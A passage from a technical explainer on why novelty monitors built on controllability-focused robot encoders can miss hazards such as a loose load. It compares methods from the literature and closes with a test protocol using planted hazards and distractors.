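Here x and x′ are two inputs, π(x) is the mentor's action for x, m is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The condition requires the mentor's action for one input to be nearly as safe for a similar input.

In the warehouse, the mentor steps right from position 6 under a secure load and left under a loose one. Under a loose load, stepping left always avoids catastrophe, while following the old advice to step right avoids it 80% of the time, so the left side of the inequality is 0.2. If the embedding contains the position and the load, the distance is 1 and the condition holds for any L of at least 0.2. If it contains only the position, the distance is 0 and no L is large enough. The theory also requires the mentor's action to be a function of the robot's input, which fails here because the mentor takes two different actions for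 the same input.

Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent need not know which embedding satisfies the condition, as long as one exists. But the agent must still compute distances in that embedding, because it asks for help when its input is too far from every stored case in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. If it computes those distances in an embedding that omits the load, the existence of a better embedding doesn't help.

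Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm extends the guarantee to agents whose actions change what they encounter later. Over T steps, the number of requests grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the input. This bound rises with n, so a designer would want a small embedding. Ignoring constant factors, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 requests with the position alone, 100,000 with the position and the load, and 740,000 with the screen as well. But the position-only embedding, which has the lowest bound, breaks the safety condition. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the agent observes everything relevant and measures distances perfectly, and they compare this to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

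*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, so the agent needs no supervision. The agent can either follow a given policy or do nothing, and it does nothing when its input looks unfamiliar. It still has to recognise unfamiliar inputs by their distance from familiar ones. If every input is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to explore. The method also depends on doing nothing being safe. In the warehouse, this is true at position 6 but may not be true directly under the load.

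### When asking can change the outcome

Even a correct alarm is useful only if the mentor, or the pause while the robot waits, can affect what happens. Suppose the robot is at position 6 under a loose load and asks for help. With probability q the mentor recognises the danger and holds it back, and otherwise the mentor waves it on. Going ahead alone is worth −19.2 points, and asking is worth

−0.5 − 19.2(1 − q).

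Asking is therefore better if q is above 2.6%, so even a rather inattentive mentor is worth consulting when the stakes are this high. But a remote mentor who sees only the robot's position on a map has a q of zero, so asking wastes half a point.

Whether a pause protects the robot until the mentor answers depends on where the robot is. Stopping at position 6 keeps it clear of the load for as long as the mentor needs. If the load comes loose while the robot is at position 7, the robot should move away before asking the mentor. It could not use a high novelty score to choose between stopping and moving away.

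Some systems therefore estimate the benefit of help directly. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot learns to predict how well it would do alone and how much a person's intervention would help. It asked for help more often as the predicted benefit rose. In simulation it did better than fixed-threshold rules, and in a study with a physical robot it explored more effectively and gave its supervisors less work. The tests covered only one exploration task. Both predictions use the same learned embedding, so if that embedding left out a hazard, the robot would predict the same benefit from help whether or not the hazard was present.

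## Ways to keep hazards visible, and what each costs

Suppose a paper banner hangs beside the load. In the recordings, both sway now and then, independently and equally often, and neither touches the robot. Only the load could crush the robot, but nothing in the recordings shows this. Swapping the two in every image would produce recordings exactly as probable as the real ones.

Let σ be that swap, and let J be any training loss that depends only on observations and actions. Then

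J(φ) = J(φ∘σ),

where φ∘σ is the encoder that swaps the load and the banner before applying φ. If φ keeps the load and drops the banner, φ∘σ keeps the banner and drops the load, at the same loss. Training may produce an encoder that keeps both, neither, or one of them by chance, but the loss cannot favour the load.

Real objects look different from each other, so the swap is never exact. An encoder might keep the load because it covers more pixels than the banner. But an encoder that selects by size would also keep a large banner and drop a small frayed cable.

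Pendharkar's experiment with single bits comes close to measuring this symmetry. It had two uncontrollable bits that behaved identically, but only one of them decided the reward. Only rewards, or recorded actions that responded to the relevant bit, distinguished the two. Pendharkar points out that the fixes people use to suppress distractors also suppress the relevant bit.

To favour the load over distractors, a designer therefore needs a reward signal, a mentor's behaviour, or prior knowledge of what the objects are. Otherwise, the designer can keep both hazards and distractors and accept the false alarms.

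Bastankhah and colleagues measured how the recorded behaviour affects whether an encoder keeps something the agent can't control, although they were studying noise rather than hazards. They trained AC-State encoders in a simulated maze with one irrelevant noise variable, using a policy that combined a move towards a fixed goal with a push that depended on the noise. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, the encoder largely ignored it. The encoder represented the noise more at 60% independence, and more still at 20%. They present this as a weakness of AC-State, since a designer may not know which noise a policy should ignore. For hazards it could help, because a mentor who swerves away from loose loads may cause the encoder to keep them. But the encoder would also keep distractors that the mentor responds to, such as a noticeboard they often stop to read.

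### Keeping the uncontrollable part

Instead of deleting uncontrollable features, an encoder can store them separately. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, divide the embedding into a controllable part z_c and an uncontrollable part z_u. They train it without rewards, using the loss

L = L_c + L_u + L_H − L_adv.

- L_c is the error of a forward model that predicts the next z_c from the whole embedding and the action.
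- L_u is the error of a forward model that predicts the next z_u from the current z_u alone. Features that respond to the action would raise this error.
- L_H falls as the embeddings of different observations move apart, which prevents collapse.
- L_adv is the error of a network that tries to work out z_u from z_c. The encoder learns to make this error large.

The last term is needed because L_c does not keep uncontrollable features, such as a falling ball, out of z_c. The ball is as easy to predict with the action as without it.

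Kooi and colleagues tested the method on *catcher*, the game where an encoder trained by action prediction had failed to represent the falling fruit. With the split, z_c tracked the paddle and z_u tracked the fruit. They also tested it on mazes drawn at random from more than 25 million possibilities, and z_u came to represent the walls. An agent that learned to fetch a key using the frozen embedding did about as well as one whose encoder learned from the reward. The agent with the frozen embedding did better when it used a planner that looked three steps ahead.

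Replacing L_c with an inverse loss made the two parts separate less cleanly, and the agent did poorly. The paper explains this with the example of a dead end where only one move is possible. All the other actions leave the agent where it was, so no network can tell which of them the agent took, but a forward model can still predict the result of each.

A designer could compute a separate novelty score on z_u, or on the uncontrollable half that the planner in *CF-JEPA* does not use. Kooi and colleagues did not test this. They mention safety only as future work, suggesting that a planner might avoid certain regions of the embedding. They also chose their settings by inspecting plots of the embedding, which would be harder in a complicated scene.

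Such a monitor would probably register a loose load if the load had sometimes come loose in training and stayed loose for a while, because its state would then have been both varied and predictable. If the load was always secure in training, none of the four terms depends on how the encoder would respond to a loose one, so the split gives no assurance that the monitor would register it. The monitor would also bring back false alarms, because rearranged shelves would be as new in z_u as a hazard.

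Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, use the uncontrollable part to choose actions, not to raise alarms. Their system, Iso-Dream++, extends the earlier Iso-Dream. It has a controllable branch that receives the action and is trained partly by predicting actions, an uncontrollable branch that evolves on its own, and a static branch for the fixed background. Together the three have to reconstruct the image. Before each action, the system forecasts the uncontrollable branch several steps ahead. The policy combines these forecasts with the current controllable state, giving more weight to the forecasts most closely related to that state.

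They tested Iso-Dream++ in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a highway with 30 other moving vehicles. The reward was for distance covered, with penalties for collisions and steering. After 500,000 steps, Iso-Dream++ averaged a return of about 60. Denoised MDP, which the next part describes, reached 25, and DreamerV2, a standard world model without a split, reached 10. Iso-Dream++ did best when it forecast five steps ahead, and significantly worse with no forecasts. The uncontrollable branch mainly represented the other vehicles. Mountains and trees went mainly into the controllable branch, because steering the car moves them across the image.

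The original Iso-Dream sometimes put everything into the controllable branch, leaving the uncontrollable branch almost empty. This "training collapse" is consistent with the earlier finding that keeping extra features does not raise the inverse loss. Pan and colleagues reduce it by pairing the same state with different actions, then training the controllable branch's outputs to vary as much as possible across those actions and the uncontrollable branch's outputs to vary as little as possible.

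The controllable state can also influence the uncontrollable branch when a learned gate detects a dependency. In heavy traffic, the car overtook the vehicle in front when it had this gate. Without it, the car tended to stay behind because it could not predict that other drivers would slow down when it changed lanes.

Prior knowledge and reward both help distinguish hazards from distractors here. The designer decides whether the policy receives forecasts of uncontrollable motion, and Pan and colleagues recommend switching them off where that motion is irrelevant to the task. In CARLA, the collision penalty also gave the system an incentive to attend to vehicles.

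The method therefore suits moving hazards of a kind seen in training, such as traffic. A load that hung still throughout training would be handled by the static branch, which uses only the first few frames of a run. If the load came loose after those frames, the branch's output would still show it in place. The mismatch with the real image could trigger an alarm, but so could a harmless change, such as a new poster.

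### Sorting by control and reward together

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang and colleagues try to keep only what the agent needs for its task. In the version they use for most experiments, the model divides the state into x and y, with

p(x′ | x, a), p(y′ | y) and r = r_x(x) + r_y(y).

Only x responds to actions, and y evolves on its own. The effect of y on the reward is purely additive, so a policy can ignore y. The division is not unique, since x could contain everything and y nothing. Training therefore penalizes information in x more heavily than information in y, which favours the smallest x that still fits the data.

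Their definition of useful information excludes a traffic light, but their fitted model should keep it. The light's effect on the reward is not additive, so the model can fit the rewards only by putting the light's colour into x. Wind that pushes a sailing boat should also go into x, because y cannot influence x.

The test environment was a simulated robot desk with flickering lights, a shaky camera and a television playing videos. The robot earned reward by pressing a button that turned the television picture green. The learned x contained the arm, the button, a desk light that the button also controlled, and the greenness of the picture. The content of the videos, the camera's movement and the room's lighting went into y. Dreamer, an ordinary world model, kept everything and earned less reward.

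On three simulated movement tasks with videos in the background, Denoised MDP scored 598 on average and Dreamer scored 228. Without distractors they scored 801 and 849, a small difference given the variation between runs. When the brightness of a background patch disturbed the reward signal, Denoised MDP scored 563 and Dreamer 212, so removing an uncontrollable feature that affects the reward can help when it only adds noise.

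A monitor that used x would raise few false alarms about screens. It could catch hazards that had already changed the robot's movements or the relative value of its actions. It would miss the load if the load had done neither, and it would also miss a hazard that reduced the reward by the same amount whatever the robot did. Suppose again that the robot loses a point per step in the cold. The temperature then belongs in y. If a mentor could turn on the heating, the robot should call the mentor, but the model would learn this only from recordings that included such calls.

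### Representing what limits the agent's influence

Bastankhah and colleagues aim to keep features, such as obstacles, that the agent cannot change but that affect what it can do. They use empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent can influence its future. If the warehouse robot can step left, step right or wait, it can reach three positions in one step, and its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If something blocks the track on one side, it can reach only two positions, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

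In general, the agent has a set of policies, called skills, and Z is the skill it follows. Starting in state s₀, it reaches a later state S⁺. Its empowerment is

E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀),

where the maximum is over how often it uses each skill. In practice, a network guesses the skill from the start and end states,

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)),

so the method resembles action prediction with whole policies in place of single actions. It trains two encoders. The forward encoder φ represents what the agent can do from a state, and the backward encoder ψ represents how the agent could have reached it. The agent collects its own data while learning to increase its influence.

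The main theorem is that at least one set of skills with maximum empowerment ignores e, the only part of the earlier state split (y, w, e) that has no effect on control. The end value of e gives no information about the skill, and reacting to e does not add to the patterns of outcomes the agent can produce in y and w.

Both encoders then ignore e if three more conditions hold. The encoders keep no more information than they need to identify the skill, the policies use no more information about the state than their results require, and e can eventually reach any value from any other.

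Keeping w is harder to guarantee. Bastankhah and colleagues construct a case in which both encoders together lose a control-relevant difference between two states. In both states, one action always leads to outcome J and another always leads to outcome L. A third action leads to J 20% of the time from one state and 50% of the time from the other. An agent that maximises its influence never uses the third action, because that action only mixes the outcomes of the other two, so neither encoder captures the difference.

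They also prove a positive result for the version of empowerment with a fixed number of steps n. The backward encoder distinguishes every pair of values of (y, w) if two conditions hold:

- The values of y and w change deterministically.
- For every pair, the agent can reach both from some common starting state in exactly n steps.

These conditions exclude the hazards that matter here. Actions do not affect w, so if w also changes deterministically, its value after n steps depends only on its starting value. Two states with different values of w therefore cannot both be reached from the same starting state in n steps. The theorem covers a w with only one value, such as a fixed wall, but provides no guarantee for an obstacle that appears and disappears.

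The forward encoder is more promising. Suppose a door is randomly open or locked when the agent arrives. The agent reaches both situations in the same way, so the backward encoder merges them. But an open door lets the agent reach more places, so the forward encoder can distinguish the two situations. Bastankhah and colleagues confirmed this in a small example by computing the best skills exactly.

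The forward encoder also has a weakness, because it merges states from which the agent can achieve the same results using different actions. One experiment used two versions of a maze, identified by a room number in the observation. In one version, each action moved the agent twice as far, but the largest allowed action was half the size. As training progressed, the embeddings of the same position in the two versions became similar.

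The room number is uncontrollable and control-relevant, so by the definitions used here the encoder dropped a feature in w. A fault that reversed the warehouse robot's steering might disappear from the embedding in the same way, since the robot could still reach the same positions. A robot whose policy used only this embedding could move under a loose load while trying to back away from it.

The larger experiments mostly tested the removal of noise. Bastankhah and colleagues added irrelevant random variables to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and images of a kitchen. The embeddings varied about a thousand times more, or higher, with the real state than with the noise. Agents trained on the frozen embeddings scored higher than agents trained on the noisy observations. In the maze, a linear formula recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. The room number was the only uncontrollable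 feature varied in these tests that changed what actions did, so they are weak evidence that the method keeps hazards.

A monitor based on the forward encoder could detect a barrier that had sometimes limited where the robot could go, without raising alarms about the screen. It could miss a stoplight on an empty road, because the stoplight affects only the reward. A loose load would not change the robot's empowerment until it fell or blocked the track. An agent that learns about hazards from how they affect its influence would have to experience those effects first, which is reasonable for a locked door but not for a falling load.

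### Labels for reward or harm

Labels can make an encoder keep information about a hazard that has never touched the agent, because a person can mark a loose load as dangerous before it falls. In Pendharkar's experiment, reward labels on 2% of steps were enough to pass the threshold for keeping the relevant bit. With labels on 1% of steps, a classifier read the bit correctly 72% of the time.

Rare hazards need many more labels. Pendharkar's bit took each value about half the time, so 400 labelled steps included roughly 200 examples of each. If a load is loose on one step in a thousand, 400 randomly chosen steps have about a two-in-three chance of including no loose load. A designer could search for unusual steps to label, or stage some, but would first need to know what to look for.

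An encoder trained on labels also tends to leave out whatever the labels do not depend on. Bastankhah and colleagues tested bisimulation, a method that places states close together if they lead to similar rewards now and later. In a maze, the embedding represented both of the agent's coordinates when the reward depended on both, but became much less sensitive to one coordinate when the reward depended only on the other. Similarly, collision labels would not train an encoder to represent smoke that had never accompanied a collision.

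The same experiment illustrates how distractors can return. The bisimulation embedding was largely insensitive to noise that was independent from step to step, but much more sensitive to noise that was correlated over time, even though the reward did not depend on it. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute this to the method's forward model, which could predict the correlated noise, so different noise values led to different predicted futures.

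Labels can still carry over to objects that look different but behave alike. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tests a safety filter that overrides a robot before it spills sweets from a bag. The filter had trained only with a red bag on a wooden table. When the robot replayed a movement known to cause a spill, the filter prevented the spill with green and purple bags and against a new background. The paper suggests that a large pretrained image encoder recognised the bags as equivalent. If so, prior knowledge extended the labels to new colours. The only hazard tested was a spill, so the test does not show whether the filter would respond to a different kind of danger.

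### A second, unfiltered monitor

A designer can also leave the inverse-dynamics embedding unchanged and run a second novelty monitor on the observation. This monitor does not need examples of harm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), for example, trains its scores only on successful robot runs and treats unlikely observations as signs of possible failure. The difficulty is combining the two monitors' scores.

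Suppose the robot is at position 6, and the wall beside it has a blank patch where someone might hang a poster. The filtered score uses only the position. The unfiltered score is the Mahalanobis score from the earlier example, with a threshold of 40. It is about 19 in a familiar scene and about 119 when a feature that never varied in training changes. The table shows each score divided by its threshold, so a value above 1 means an alarm.

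| Rule | Familiar scene | Loose load | New poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered score only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfiltered score only | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Product of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying the two scores gives 0 whenever the filtered score is 0, however large the unfiltered score is. Never Give Up multiplies its two signals, which suits exploration because the agent is meant to ignore whatever it cannot control. For a safety alarm, taking the larger score works better because either monitor can then trigger the alarm alone.

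An alarm based on the smaller score goes off only when both monitors' scores are high. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* for robots that learn from demonstrations. One score measures how unfamiliar the observation is, and the other measures how uncertain the robot is about its next actions. They require both to be high because robots can often cope with new scenes, and because successful runs also include moments of uncertainty. Across five simulated and real environments, they report predicting failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods.

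This rule works well when the robot's uncertainty is a good guide to danger. It would fail under the loose load, where the robot confidently steps right as it always has. A second monitor adds protection only if it uses information the first lacks, but the novelty score also uses the policy's own encoder, so if that encoder omitted the load, neither score would change.

Basing the alarm on the larger score causes more false alarms. If each monitor gives a false alarm on 5% of familiar scenes, the combined rate can be as high as 10%, and is 9.75% if the errors are independent. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 5%, the designer could set each monitor's rate to 2.5%. Requiring both monitors to agree keeps the combined rate at or below 5% without this adjustment, and lowers it to 0.25% if the errors are independent.

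These rates apply to familiar scenes, and harmless changes trigger more alarms. In the table, the loose load and the poster have the same pair of scores, so no combination of the two scores can separate them. With the rewards used earlier, asking at every such alarm is worthwhile only if more than 7.4% of the alarms are for loose loads. If the penalty for being crushed were 10,000 points instead of 100, about one real hazard in 1,300 alarms would be enough.

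If a mentor confirms that the poster is harmless, the robot can store the new scene as familiar and avoid repeating the false alarm. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), the answer also guides what the robot does next. When the embedding of a scene is too unlike those it knows, the robot asks an expert how the scene corresponds to familiar ones, then uses its behaviour from the matching scenes. A mentor could also say that a loose load corresponds to nothing safe. The mentor's answers are again a form of prior knowledge, as is the output of the language model that Sinha and colleagues use to decide whether a flagged object matters.

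A second television would cause more trouble than a poster, because it would keep showing new pictures. The Mahalanobis score stays low for the original screen only because it accounts for the measured variation in those pixels. A new screen would trigger alarms until the score was updated with new data, and the robot would have to decide how to respond to them in the meantime.

### A test with planted hazards and distractors

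A practitioner can find out which of these problems a particular system has by adding known hazards and known distractors to its observations and counting the two kinds of error separately. The test could run as follows:

1. Train the encoder and every monitor on recordings that contain none of the planted objects. Set the thresholds on familiar data and leave them fixed.
2. Prepare matched pairs of a hazard and a distractor, such as a loose load and a swinging banner. Match their size, position, contrast and timing as closely as possible.
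3. Include hazards that block the robot, hazards that are visible well before they touch it, and hazards that change only the reward. Include both still and flickering distractors.
4. Replay each run with and without the planted object, and compare the scores at the same time steps, so that a score that simply rises during every run does not count as a detection.
5. For hazards, report the share that raised no alarm while help could still have made a difference. For distractors, report the number of false alarms per hour of operation.

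Simulation or edited video would let the practitioner do this without endangering the robot. Edited video works only for testing alarms, because the robot in the recording cannot react to the planted object.

The two error rates should be reported separately, not averaged together. If 990 runs contain distractors and 10 contain hazards, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but misses every hazard. A test with few hazards also gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Even if a monitor detects all of 30 independent hazards of one kind, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

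If a monitor without rewards, labels or other prior knowledge detects the load more often than the banner in a matched pair, the likely cause is a remaining difference in appearance, and the advantage may vanish with another pair. If the monitor learned from labels, the test should use kinds of hazard that the labels didn't cover. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) similarly trains robot failure detectors on two of four kinds of disturbance and tests them on the other two.

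When a monitor misses a hazard, the practitioner should compare the embeddings with and without the hazard. If they are identical, no threshold will help, and the monitor needs another source of information. If they differ but the score stays below the threshold, the practitioner can try a lower threshold or a different distance measure, then use the planted distractors to count the extra false alarms.
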